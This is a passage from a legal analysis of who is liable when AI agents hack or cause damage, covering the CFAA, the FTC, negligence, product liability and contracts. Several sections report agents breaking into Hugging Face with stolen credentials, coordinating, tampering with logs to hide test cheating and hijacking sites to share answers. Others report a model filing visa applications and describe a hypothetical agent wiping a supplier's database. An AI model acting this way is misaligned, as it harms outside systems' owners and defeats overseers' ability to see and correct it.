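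Courts can treat deliberate ignorance, or wilful blindness, as knowledge. In the leading case, a patent dispute called *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a defendant must have believed that a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. Alston & Bird suggest that this could matter if a company runs powerful agents and avoids asking how they get their results.

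OpenAI's staff investigated the alerts before the July breach. They misjudged the danger and carried on, which may be careless or even reckless, but they didn't deliberately avoid learning the facts, as wilful blindness requires. It is also doubtful whether wilful blindness can satisfy the CFAA's requirement of intentional access, since the doctrine substitutes for knowledge rather than intent.

Lawyers with experience of computer crime disagree about whether prosecutors could charge a developer over its agent's hacking. Leonard Bailey, former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he "would not be looking at a CFAA charge as the statute exists today". The department's charging policy supports him, because under it prosecutors should show that the accused knew why the access was unauthorised. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks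 raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, quotes two other former Justice Department lawyers. Michael Zweiback said that prosecutors have statutes they could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and might want to make an example of one. Kiran Raj thought it would be "a pretty big stretch" to say that any of the companies had intended the hacks.

Bailey and Raj have the better argument on the text of the statute. Zweiback may be right that a determined prosecutor would try anyway, and a company under indictment might prefer to settle.

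Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, argued to Johnson that only the first company to suffer such an incident can say it didn't know its agents could behave that way. By late September Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed similar hacks, so every large developer has had notice. But a company can know that its agents might do this without knowing that they will, just as a driver who has read that brakes sometimes fail does not knowingly hit a pedestrian when his own brakes fail. If agents had escaped from nine of a company's last ten tests, a jury might well decide that the company ran the next one knowing they would escape again.

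Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told Tucker the situation was like that of a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked. The comparison fits a civil claim very well, but under the CFAA a prosecutor would have to show that the developer intended the agent to break into someone else's computer.

Congress could remove this requirement, as it did in the Clean Water Act, under which negligence is enough for a criminal conviction. In 1999 an appeals court upheld the conviction of a railway supervisor in Alaska after a backhoe operator on his project ruptured an oil pipeline. The Hawley-Murphy bill would move the CFAA in that direction.

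### The Hugging Face breach

Most of the elements of the information offence would be easy to prove against OpenAI. Hugging Face's servers are protected computers. The agents used stolen credentials and exploited security weaknesses, so they plainly entered without authorisation, and they obtained private code and data. The law firm Mishcon de Reya concluded that such conduct would probably fall within the CFAA if a human had done it, but that the lack of an individual directing it complicates the case.

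The damage offences also require damage, which the statute defines as harm to the integrity or availability of data or a system. Copying a file doesn't obviously qualify, but running unauthorised code on the servers might. OpenAI would dispute this, but it probably wouldn't need to win that argument.

The case would probably fail on the requirement of intentional access. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports what Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told senators about the operation. OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face. The agents also spent days trying to hide their cheating on the test, partly by interfering with logs. This tampering is alarming, but it helps OpenAI's defence because it makes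 staff less likely to have known about the attack.

Prosecutors would look for signs that OpenAI had expected trouble. A blog post, *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, points to the research paper on ExploitGym, published on 11 May and co-written by OpenAI staff. In the paper's tests, the model GPT-5.5 captured 210 "flags", pieces of text that prove a successful break-in. Only 120 counted, because in the other 90 cases the model had used a different weakness from the one assigned. The post treats this as a warning that OpenAI ignored. It was a warning that agents would depart from their instructions, but finding another way into the target is quite different from leaving the test and attacking another company.

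There may be better evidence from the same month. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an MIT Technology Review article, says outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems in May to share test answers. If OpenAI's staff knew about this before July, the argument for recklessness is much stronger. It isn't clear when they found out, and even proving recklessness wouldn't establish the missing intent.

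Investigators could still find evidence of intent, such as a message showing that an employee knew on 12 July that agents were inside Hugging Face and left them running. A jury could reasonably infer from such a message that the employee intended the access to continue. Without such evidence, Weil's worry that nobody may be liable, which Stanciuc reports, seems justified as far as federal hacking law goes.

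### The visa applications

A CFAA charge over the visa applications would run into trouble earlier, on authorization. The State Department's application form was on a live public website, and the offence of trespassing on a government computer covers only non-public computers. The department presumably wants only real applicants to use the form, but *Van Buren* makes it hard to prosecute someone for hacking just because they used it for a forbidden purpose. Some of the other cases Anthropic disclosed in October fit the statute better, such as Claude's access to data without the required token, but a prosecutor would still have to find a person who intended that access.

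Laws on false statements look more promising at first. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to "knowingly and willfully" make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. Section 1546 covers visa fraud, including false statements made under oath or penalty of perjury in an immigration application.

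A statement is material if it has a natural tendency to influence an official decision, even if it didn't. Anthropic could argue that incomplete applications had no chance of influencing a decision. A prosecutor could answer that the applications gave false details about an applicant, and that visa officers rely on such details. This dispute probably wouldn't matter, because both provisions require a person who knew the statement was false, and nobody at Anthropic appears to have known that the applications existed when the model sent them.

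The Super Intelligence Force nevertheless described Anthropic's use of government systems as "fraudulent", according to Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The term is legally inaccurate unless somebody intended to deceive the government. It might apply if an employee had noticed an early application and let the model submit more, but there is no sign that this happened.

False-statement law is a greater danger to a company after an incident. An employee who tells federal investigators that a model submitted two applications, knowing it submitted twenty, commits a crime. If the employee lied to protect the company, the company is probably guilty too.

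### The limited right to sue

The problem of intent remains when a victim sues under the CFAA, because the victim must also prove a violation of the statute, though only to the lower civil standard. In a typical business case, the victim must also show at least $5,000 of loss within a one-year period and sue within two years. The cost of investigating an intrusion counts as loss, so Hugging Face would almost certainly meet the threshold.

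The statute also bars CFAA suits for "the negligent design or manufacture of computer hardware, computer software, or firmware". Congress added this sentence in 2001, two years after Toshiba agreed to a settlement worth about $2 billion in a case over faulty floppy-disk controllers, which included a CFAA claim. A victim therefore can't use the CFAA to sue a developer for training its model carelessly or writing poor containment software.

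The bar may not cover OpenAI's decision to resume its tests on 7 July, because a court could reasonably distinguish running software from designing it. But the victim would still need to prove that OpenAI intended the access, so winning this argument wouldn't help much. The bar applies only to suits under the CFAA, not to ordinary negligence claims.

*Media Monitor* reports that Hugging Face has chosen not to sue. On 29 September a campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's computer-access law. Liu reports that the group wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and isn't asking for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The California statute gives the right to sue to owners and lessees of the affected computers or data, so the group may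 struggle to show that it is entitled to sue.

### The June executive order and criminal enforcement

Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), contains one section on criminal enforcement. It directs the attorney general to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and the identity fraud and wire fraud laws against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without ...", specifically including people who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose.

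The section doesn't mention developers, though "anyone" is broad enough to include a developer that sends its own agent to hack a competitor. The access must already be illegal, however, so the CFAA's requirement of intent still applies. The heading, "Protection Against Criminal Actors", suggests that the drafters had ordinary criminals in mind. Austin and Barsky (2026) read it the same way in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, their summary for the law firm Holland & Knight.

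Cohen and colleagues go further and write that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may face liability that "did not exist just a few months ago". That can't be literally true, because a president can tell prosecutors which cases to bring first but can't create a crime. Alston & Bird more accurately say that the order does not expand the CFAA. The order may still make prosecutors more willing to investigate.

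FBI Director Kash Patel sounded less willing when Hawley questioned him at a congressional hearing in September. Tucker reports that Patel wanted to pursue people who create rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". Nobody has accused OpenAI or Anthropic of that. Blanche said the Justice Department would investigate anyone associated with AI who violated criminal law, but this statement doesn't commit the department to any particular action.

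Hugging Face contacted law enforcement when it discovered the intrusion, according to the legal news site Above the Law. The FBI had announced no investigation by 24 September, and neither it nor the Justice Department appears to have announced a criminal investigation of a developer, or charges against one, by 6 December. An investigation may still be under way, since federal agents often work on a case for months before the public hears of it.

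### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act without proving that anyone intended harm. A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. A practice is deceptive if it misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

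The FTC has used its unfairness power for years against companies with poor data security, and an appeals court approved this in 2015 in a case against the Wyndham hotel group. Hugging Face's users could not have protected themselves from OpenAI's agents, but it is less clear that they suffered substantial injury, because the known damage was small. The FTC's better argument would be that resuming the tests in July was likely to cause injury, whatever the eventual damage. The visa applications would be a weaker case, since the State Department is not a consumer.

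Ferguson has taken a narrow view of unfairness. In 2024, as an ordinary commissioner, he dissented from a settlement with Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. According to Zweifel-Keegan, he argued that the FTC needs proof of substantial injury and should not punish a developer because other people could misuse a general-purpose tool. The agency later withdrew the order against Rytr. Ferguson's reasoning doesn't protect OpenAI in the Hugging Face case, because no third party misused the agents and OpenAI was running them itself.

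The FTC's power to police deception depends on what a company has told the public. Zweifel-Keegan writes that the FTC can enforce commitments like those the developers made at the White House in September, but it could do so only indirectly. If a company falsely told customers that it followed the accord, the FTC could sue over that claim, but breaking a promise to the president does not by itself deceive a consumer. The September commitments also can't make conduct in July deceptive.

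The FTC is the only federal enforcement agency known to be investigating. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported on 30 September that the agency had opened its investigation earlier in the year. On 14 October, the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are legally enforceable requests for evidence (also covered in CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Curi's source said that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The agency also planned to make senior executives testify.

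METR's inclusion is odd, because section 5 generally doesn't apply to nonprofits. The FTC may mainly want METR's documents about the developers. What the FTC collects could also be used outside consumer protection, since the agency can pass evidence of a crime to the Justice Department.

The FTC generally can't fine a developer for a first violation of section 5, though some of the experts who spoke to Johnson thought it could fine developers by treating hacks by their agents as unfair or deceptive. The Supreme Court also ruled in 2021, in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, that the agency can't recover money for consumers through its usual route to federal court. A slower route remains, but where no specific rule applies, the FTC must first win an administrative case and then show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent, which would be difficult in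 the case of an escaped agent.

The usual result of a successful case is an order, often lasting 20 years, that tells the company how to behave. Civil penalties become available if the company breaks the order, at a little over $50,000 per violation. If OpenAI had already been under such an order in July, and a court had counted each agent that took part in the breach as one violation, the maximum would have been roughly

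700 × $50,000 = $35 million.

Courts have some freedom in how they count violations, and the total penalty can be far larger than the fine for a single violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had broken an earlier privacy order.

An FTC order against OpenAI could require it to seal its tests, keep detailed logs and submit to outside audits. The order would have to be specific, because in 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order that required LabMD, a medical testing company, to maintain reasonable data security without defining what that meant. The FTC would therefore have to write detailed safety rules for at least one AI developer, work the administration says liability makes unnecessary.

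## Whether the developer or the deployer pays in a civil suit

Federal enforcement seldom compensates victims, so those who want money will usually have to sue, mostly under state law. Eastland reports that retailers, airlines and Wall Street firms now use AI agents and tools in their own operations, so a suit may well involve a deployer as well as a developer.

In a hypothetical case, a supermarket chain builds a purchasing agent on a developer's model and tells it to make sure the shelves are full by Monday. When a food wholesaler's website rejects one of its orders, the agent finds an old password in an email, logs in to the wholesaler's stock system, and wipes the database while trying to release the goods itself. The cold stores take their settings from that database, so $8 million worth of food spoils. Rebuilding the system costs $12 million, and the wholesaler loses $80 million in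 profit before it can reopen, for a total loss of $100 million.

The wholesaler would probably sue both companies for negligence and the developer for supplying a defective product. A claim under the CFAA would add little, because it would require someone to have intended the break-in.

### Duty to a stranger

A negligence claim fails if the defendant owed the victim no duty of care. The supermarket plainly owed one, since it trades with the wholesaler and connected the agent to the wholesaler's website. The developer has no contract with the wholesaler and may never have heard of it.

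Lack of a contract with the injured person stopped being a complete defence in 1916, when New York's highest court decided *MacPherson v. Buick*. A wheel collapsed on a car that Buick had sold to a dealer, and the court let the injured driver sue Buick because Buick could foresee that somebody other than the dealer would drive the car. The same court set a limit in *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928). Railway staff helping a passenger onto a train knocked a parcel of fireworks from his arms, and the explosion toppled some scales onto a woman further down the platform. She lost because nothing about the parcel had suggested a danger to her.

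The wholesaler is closer to the Buick driver than to Mrs Palsgraf. A purchasing agent deals with suppliers all day, so suppliers are the people most likely to suffer if it ignores refusals. The developer would have a better argument if it had sold only a general-purpose model and did not know what the supermarket was building.

One pending case also involves a claim by someone outside the conversation with the AI. A woman has sued OpenAI in a Florida federal court, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who carried out the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A win for OpenAI would be of limited help to the developer in the supermarket case, because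 courts are reluctant to hold one party liable for another person's deliberate crime, and no such crime was involved in wiping the database.

The wholesaler must also show that this general kind of harm was foreseeable, but need not show that the exact sequence of events was. After the Hugging Face breach, a developer can hardly say that nobody expected a model to break into an outsider's system to finish a task.

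The supermarket may know much less than the developer. If the developer told customers to keep passwords where the agent can't access them, the supermarket looks careless for ignoring that instruction. If the developer knew of the danger and gave no warning, a jury would probably put more of the fault on the developer.

### Causation

The wholesaler next has to prove that a precaution the defendant failed to take would probably have prevented the loss. This is easy to prove against the supermarket, because if it had required an employee to approve anything the agent did outside the ordering site, the agent could not have deleted the database.

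It is harder to prove against the developer, because a model can behave differently each time it attempts the same task. Suppose an expert replays the supermarket's instructions 1,000 times. The model as sold wipes the database in 40 runs, and a version with extra safety training does so in 10. The training would have prevented

(40 − 10) ÷ 40 = 75%

of these accidents. That is more than half, so the wholesaler can say that the training would probably have saved its database. But if the trained version had wiped the database in 25 runs, the figure would be 37.5%, and the wholesaler would get nothing from the developer on this ground.

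When the same accident happens to many victims, the all-or-nothing rule could let a developer that skipped the weaker training win every case, even though skipping it would have caused more than a third of the accidents. Some courts have relaxed the rule for patients whose doctors reduced their chance of survival, and let those patients recover for the lost chance, but courts have seldom done so outside medicine. The wholesaler would do better to look for a precaution that works nearly every time, such as a block on using passwords that the customer never gave the agent.

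The replay also requires evidence that the wholesaler doesn't have. The supermarket has the agent's instructions and logs, if it kept them, and only the developer can run the old version of a closed model. A court can order both companies to cooperate, but it can't recover records that nobody kept.

The developer would also argue that the supermarket's own carelessness was the real cause. Courts let a defendant escape liability for this reason only if the other party's conduct was extraordinary. Leaving an old password in an email is common enough that a developer ought to expect it. The argument would therefore probably reduce the developer's share of the damages but not eliminate it.

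### Purely financial loss

The rule against recovering purely financial losses in negligence could bar recovery of most of the $100 million. California's Supreme Court applied the rule in 2019 to the Aliso Canyon gas leak, which had driven thousands of families near Los Angeles from their homes. Local businesses sued the gas company over lost customers. The court rejected their claims, largely because such losses spread through an economy with no obvious limit.

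The wholesaler has a stronger case than those businesses because the agent entered the wholesaler's system and destroyed something there. The spoiled food is certainly property damage, but it is less clear whether a deleted database is. The best-known rulings on that question come from disputes over the wording of insurance policies. In 2000, a federal judge in Arizona ruled that Ingram Micro, a computer distributor, had suffered physical damage when a power cut wiped the programming from its machines. In 2003, a federal appeals court ruled in a case about America Online that data and software are not tangible property.

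Under the first approach, the wholesaler can claim the rebuilding costs and the lost profit as consequences of the damage. Under the second, it may recover little more than the $8 million the food was worth.

Some states make exceptions for victims the defendant could have identified in advance. When hackers stole card numbers from the retailer BJ's Wholesale Club and the payment processor Heartland, banks sued to recover the cost of dealing with the stolen cards. A federal appeals court rejected Sovereign Bank's claim against BJ's in 2008 under Pennsylvania law. Another federal appeals court let the banks' claim against Heartland continue in 2013 under New Jersey law, partly because Heartland knew which banks a breach would hurt. The wholesaler could make that argument more easily against the supermarket, which has a list of its suppliers, than against the developer.

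It could also sue the supermarket for breach of contract if their supply agreement covers access to each other's systems. Contract law allows claims for lost profit that negligence law often bars. The rule on financial loss therefore tends to protect developers more than deployers, which works against Bessent's idea that creators should be liable for what they build.

### Whether an AI model is a product

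The wholesaler could bring a product liability claim even though it bought nothing from the developer. California extended strict product liability to bystanders in 1969, after an allegedly defective car swerved into oncoming traffic and hit another car. But the developer would argue that it sells access to a service, and that a model it runs on its own computers is no more a product than an accountant's advice.

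Courts have traditionally limited product liability to tangible things. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the information in a book is not a product, though it suggested that software might be. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), another appeals court rejected a product liability claim over an algorithm that New Jersey judges used to decide whom to release before trial.

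The most useful decision for the wholesaler is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself following long conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains that the company argued, among other things, that software is not a tangible good. On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the product claims in federal court in central Florida. She treated the app as a product where the harm came from its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

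That distinction favours the wholesaler, because wiping a database is not an idea or an expression, whereas much of what a chatbot does is talk. Conway also said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. A First Amendment defence would be harder still for a developer whose agent had deleted somebody's files.

Conway's treatment of Google may matter more, because the supermarket's agent combines the developer's model with the supermarket's software. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to Character.AI and supplied the computing power it ran on. Conway accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component if, as alleged, it had substantially participated in building its models into the app. On this reasoning, a developer that sent engineers to help the supermarket build its agent could be liable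 for the way the parts worked together, but one that just sold access on standard terms would normally be liable only if the model itself was defective.

*Garcia* was one trial judge's decision to let a case continue, made at a stage when she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and it binds no other court. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) presents it as an extension of rulings on social media addiction, in which judges looked at how a platform was designed and what it did, so the decision is less of an outlier. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that early wins like this may give plaintiffs "false hope". Both could be right, since a claim that survives dismissal can still fail at trial.

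The wholesaler would then have to prove a defect. It might point to a simple alternative design in which the agent asks for confirmation before deleting anything. If the developer offered that feature and the supermarket switched it off, the product claim would be much weaker. Product liability also doesn't solve the problem of financial loss, because it usually covers only injury and damage to other property.

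A European Union directive settles the main point by counting software, including AI, as a product. Member states had to put it into national law by 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, so a wholesaler could not use it.

### The suits over chatbots

No American court appears to have held an AI developer liable at trial for harm of this kind. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle *Garcia* and several related suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). They disclosed no terms, and the filings contain no admission of liability. The court then dismissed *Garcia*, giving the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*), so no jury decided whether the app was defective.

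In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT acted as his "suicide coach". OpenAI denies responsibility for his death, and argued in its response that November that he had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use. The case does not appear to have produced a verdict or a ruling on responsibility. California's courts are handling many of the other private suits against OpenAI together, as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431.

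Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and on 14 October the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits in their own state courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main allegation is that OpenAI deceptively presented its products as safe, especially for children. The October suits also mention rogue agents and cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face breach. Iowa's suit is the one most worth following because it includes a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

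These nine suits were still at an early stage in December, and no court is known to have ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law. A state suing over deceptive claims doesn't have to show that OpenAI owed a duty to any particular stranger, so a victory for Iowa would do little to help a wholesaler prove negligence. The documents that emerged from Iowa's suit might help, however.

The private chatbot cases are only partial guides to a claim over an agent. In most of them the person harmed was using the product, so the developer can rely on its terms of use and the user's own choices. The wholesaler had not agreed to anything, and all it did was refuse an order. The chatbot cases also usually involve death or injury, so they avoid the rule on financial loss, which could defeat most of the wholesaler's claim. The company that ran the chatbot was the obvious defendant, so those cases offer little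 guidance on how to divide a loss between a developer and a business customer.

### The deployer's responsibility for its agent

The supermarket might argue that the agent acted by itself. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the airline's chatbot told him that customers could claim a bereavement discount after buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims after the trip, and it refused to pay. It argued that it was not liable for information the chatbot had given, and the tribunal understood it to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

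In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, rejected this and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees, and the airline said it would comply. The decision is Canadian, sets no binding precedent and concerns a customer who relied on bad information. It would still be hard for the supermarket to escape the basic principle that a company is responsible for what the software it uses does in its business.

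American contract law already treats orders similarly. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, software can form a binding contract even if no employee knew about it. If the agent had ordered 40,000 turkeys by mistake, the supermarket would probably owe the wholesaler for them, unless the mistake was obvious. Destroying a database is not an order, so the wholesaler would have to show that the supermarket carelessly instructed or supervised the agent.

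In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023, Derek Mobley sued the software's supplier. He alleged that the hiring software Workday sells to employers had screened him out because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California let his main claims continue on the theory that Workday was acting as the employers' legal agent, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so.

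Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, reports that the judge refused in June 2026 to dismiss claims against Workday. The company had argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply. Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says* reports that the judge called this argument "odd", since it would seem to expose a California company to the laws of every other state and country.

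On 10 November Workday asked the judge to stop the applicants from suing as a group. It describes itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday says that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also disputes causation, arguing that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. The hearing is on 9 March 2027.

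A developer will say much the same about a purchasing agent, and *Mobley* shows that the argument doesn't always end a case early. But the discrimination laws in *Mobley* expressly cover an employer's agents. Negligence law has no such provision for a supermarket's software supplier, so the wholesaler could use Lin's reasoning about delegation but not her legal basis.

### How contracts move the loss

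A court decides what the wholesaler can collect and from whom. The contract between the developer and the supermarket may then shift the loss between them. Such contracts usually set rules for how the customer may use the model, cap what the developer owes the customer, and require each side to indemnify the other against certain claims.

Usage rules help a developer show that the customer was at fault. Anthropic's usage policy, for example, forbids using Claude to compromise computer systems. The supermarket never meant to do that, so the two sides would argue over whether it broke the rule.

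The caps are low compared with the harm an agent could do. OpenAI's 2023 business terms and Anthropic's 2025 commercial terms both limit most claims to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the supermarket pays the developer $2 million a year, and a court orders the supermarket to pay the wholesaler $90 million, of which the developer was responsible for $60 million, the cap could limit what the supermarket recovers from the developer to $2 million, or about 2% of the award. The wholesaler never signed the contract, so the cap does not bind it, and its choice of whom to sue could decide who ends up paying.

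The indemnity in OpenAI's 2023 terms required business customers to cover claims by outsiders related to any application they built on its models, which would include the supermarket's agent. The indemnity in Anthropic's 2025 terms covered claims over the data customers put in or over use that broke Anthropic's rules. If the supermarket had followed those rules, it would have a fair argument that it owed Anthropic nothing. Courts in many states also refuse to make a customer pay for the other side's negligence unless the contract clearly says so.

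Both developers promise to defend business customers against certain claims that their models infringe copyright or other intellectual property, so they will take on some legal risk when customers insist. Their standard terms have not offered the same protection against damage caused by agents, though a very large customer may be able to negotiate it.

A contractual cap on liability may also fail if the developer was grossly negligent, because caps often don't cover an extreme failure to take care. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers, and Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. Delta says it lost more than $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the damages should be in the single-digit millions at most. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let Delta pursue a claim of gross negligence. The case didn't involve an AI agent, but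 a customer trying to get past an AI developer's cap would probably make a similar argument.

### Dividing a $100 million loss

Suppose the wholesaler wins and the court accepts its full $100 million claim. The jury assigns 60% of the fault to the developer for selling a model that used other people's passwords, 30% to the supermarket for failing to supervise the model, and 10% to the wholesaler for leaving an old password active. The supermarket, however, has gone bankrupt and can't pay any of its share.

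In most states, the wholesaler's claim falls to $90 million because of its own fault. If each defendant owes only its own share, the wholesaler collects $60 million from the developer and loses the supermarket's $30 million. Under joint and several liability, the wholesaler can demand the whole $90 million from either defendant. The developer then pays all of it and is left with a worthless $30 million claim against the supermarket.

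Some states take a middle course and divide a bankrupt defendant's share among everyone else at fault. The developer and the wholesaler were responsible for 60 and 10 percentage points, so the developer takes on six-sevenths of the missing $30 million:

$60 million + (60 ÷ 70) × $30 million ≈ $85.7 million.

A few states still follow an older and harsher rule, under which a victim who was even slightly negligent recovers nothing.

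| Rule | Example | Developer pays | Wholesaler bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each defendant owes only its own share | Florida | $60 million | $40 million |
| The bankrupt share falls on everyone else at fault | Some states | $85.7 million | $14.3 million |
| Either defendant owes the full award | California, for financial and property losses | $90 million | $10 million |
| Any fault by the victim defeats a negligence claim | Virginia | $0 | $100 million |

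If the supermarket were solvent, the wholesaler would get $90 million under each of the first three rules. The choice between them matters when a deployer can't pay, and many deployers of AI agents will be small businesses. (Insurance may help, if the policy covers damage by an AI agent.)

Joint and several liability gives a developer a reason to care who its customers are. It might refuse to sell a powerful agent to a firm with no money, or require the firm to carry insurance. If each side owes only its own share, the developer can sell to the same firm and leave outsiders with the risk. But joint liability can be very unfair to a defendant that was barely involved. A developer that was 5% at fault could have to pay the full $90 million because everyone else was broke. Texas limits this by imposing joint liability, in most cases, only on a defendant that was more than 50% at fault. That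 seems a sensible compromise, and in this example the Texas rule would make the developer pay in full. Even if Congress enacted strict liability like that in the CLAIM Act draft, it would need to deal separately with a bankrupt deployer's share.

### The Binance theft

In some cases the deployer's conduct matters far more than the model. On 29 October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, after using one of its internal AI tools to help them reach the money. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies the accusation.

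*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Binance's incident report, which describes a slow attack. In June an engineer on the exchange's wallet team downloaded a developer tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced his computer, but the hackers had learned who his colleagues were. In September another engineer, who was looking for a new job, had several interviews with a fake company and downloaded a coding test that contained malware. On 20 October the hackers used his computer and the AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to start emptying the wallets. They were still taking money nearly four hours after the first theft, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Binance*.

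Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, thinks the AI tool was the only new part of the attack. The rest relied on familiar methods, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software. "None of it required a model", he says in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. Criminals were directing the tool, so it was not a rogue agent as the press uses the term.

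Suppose the tool ran on an outside developer's model and Binance sued that developer. Binance would have to show that the model was defective or that the developer had been careless, and that a better model would probably have stopped the theft. The developer would reply that Binance decided what the tool could reach, that the hackers were already inside its network, and that Binance had known since June that somebody was targeting the wallet team. The developer would probably win unless the model had ignored an obvious safeguard.

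Even a small share of the fault would be expensive, however. If a jury assigned 70% to the hackers, 25% to Binance and 5% to the developer, the developer would owe $315 million for its own share of the $6.3 billion. If it also had to cover the hackers' share, it would owe $4.7 billion. State laws differ on whether a careless defendant can reduce its share by blaming a criminal who will never appear in court, so a developer could face either result.

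Binance has instead pursued the thieves. In November it obtained an order from a court in Abu Dhabi freezing up to $6.5 billion in assets linked to them (Malinga, 2026, *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto*). By 3 November about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had already been frozen or intercepted. Binance has also promised to cover its customers' losses, which spares them a difficult lawsuit. The same month, a federal judge in California permanently dismissed a proposed class action against another exchange, OKCoin, over thefts by hackers. Law360's *OKCoin Beats $2M Hacker Crypto Theft Suit* reports that the judge did not think the exchange was liable just because it lacked certain safeguards.

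## Whether developers and insurers could cover a large loss

A developer that owed $4.7 billion after a theft like Binance's could pay only if it or its insurer had the money, as the richest developers probably do. None of them could pay for the disasters that some of their own executives warn about, and a company has little financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds what it can pay.

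### How a company's assets limit deterrence

Suppose a developer's work carries a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm to outsiders. The expected harm is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion.

If the developer has $200 billion in assets, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is only

0.01 × $200 billion = $2 billion.

A $3 billion precaution that removed the risk would benefit society by more than it cost, but it would leave the developer $1 billion worse off. Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it doesn't have enough money to pay what a court could order. Shavell set out the problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Strict liability doesn't solve it, because making a company liable for more harm doesn't increase what it can pay.

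The developer in this example also has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the first $200 billion. A system that stopped an escaped agent early and cut the harm from $1 trillion to $300 billion would save the public $700 billion but would not reduce the developer's own loss.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October so that it could sell shares to the public, gives an idea of the real numbers. The company has about $131 billion on hand and has committed itself to roughly $800 billion of spending on computing, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If Anthropic went bankrupt owing victims $1 trillion, its computing suppliers would probably rank alongside them. If those suppliers claimed the full $800 billion, everyone would get

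$131 billion ÷ $1.8 trillion ≈ 7 cents

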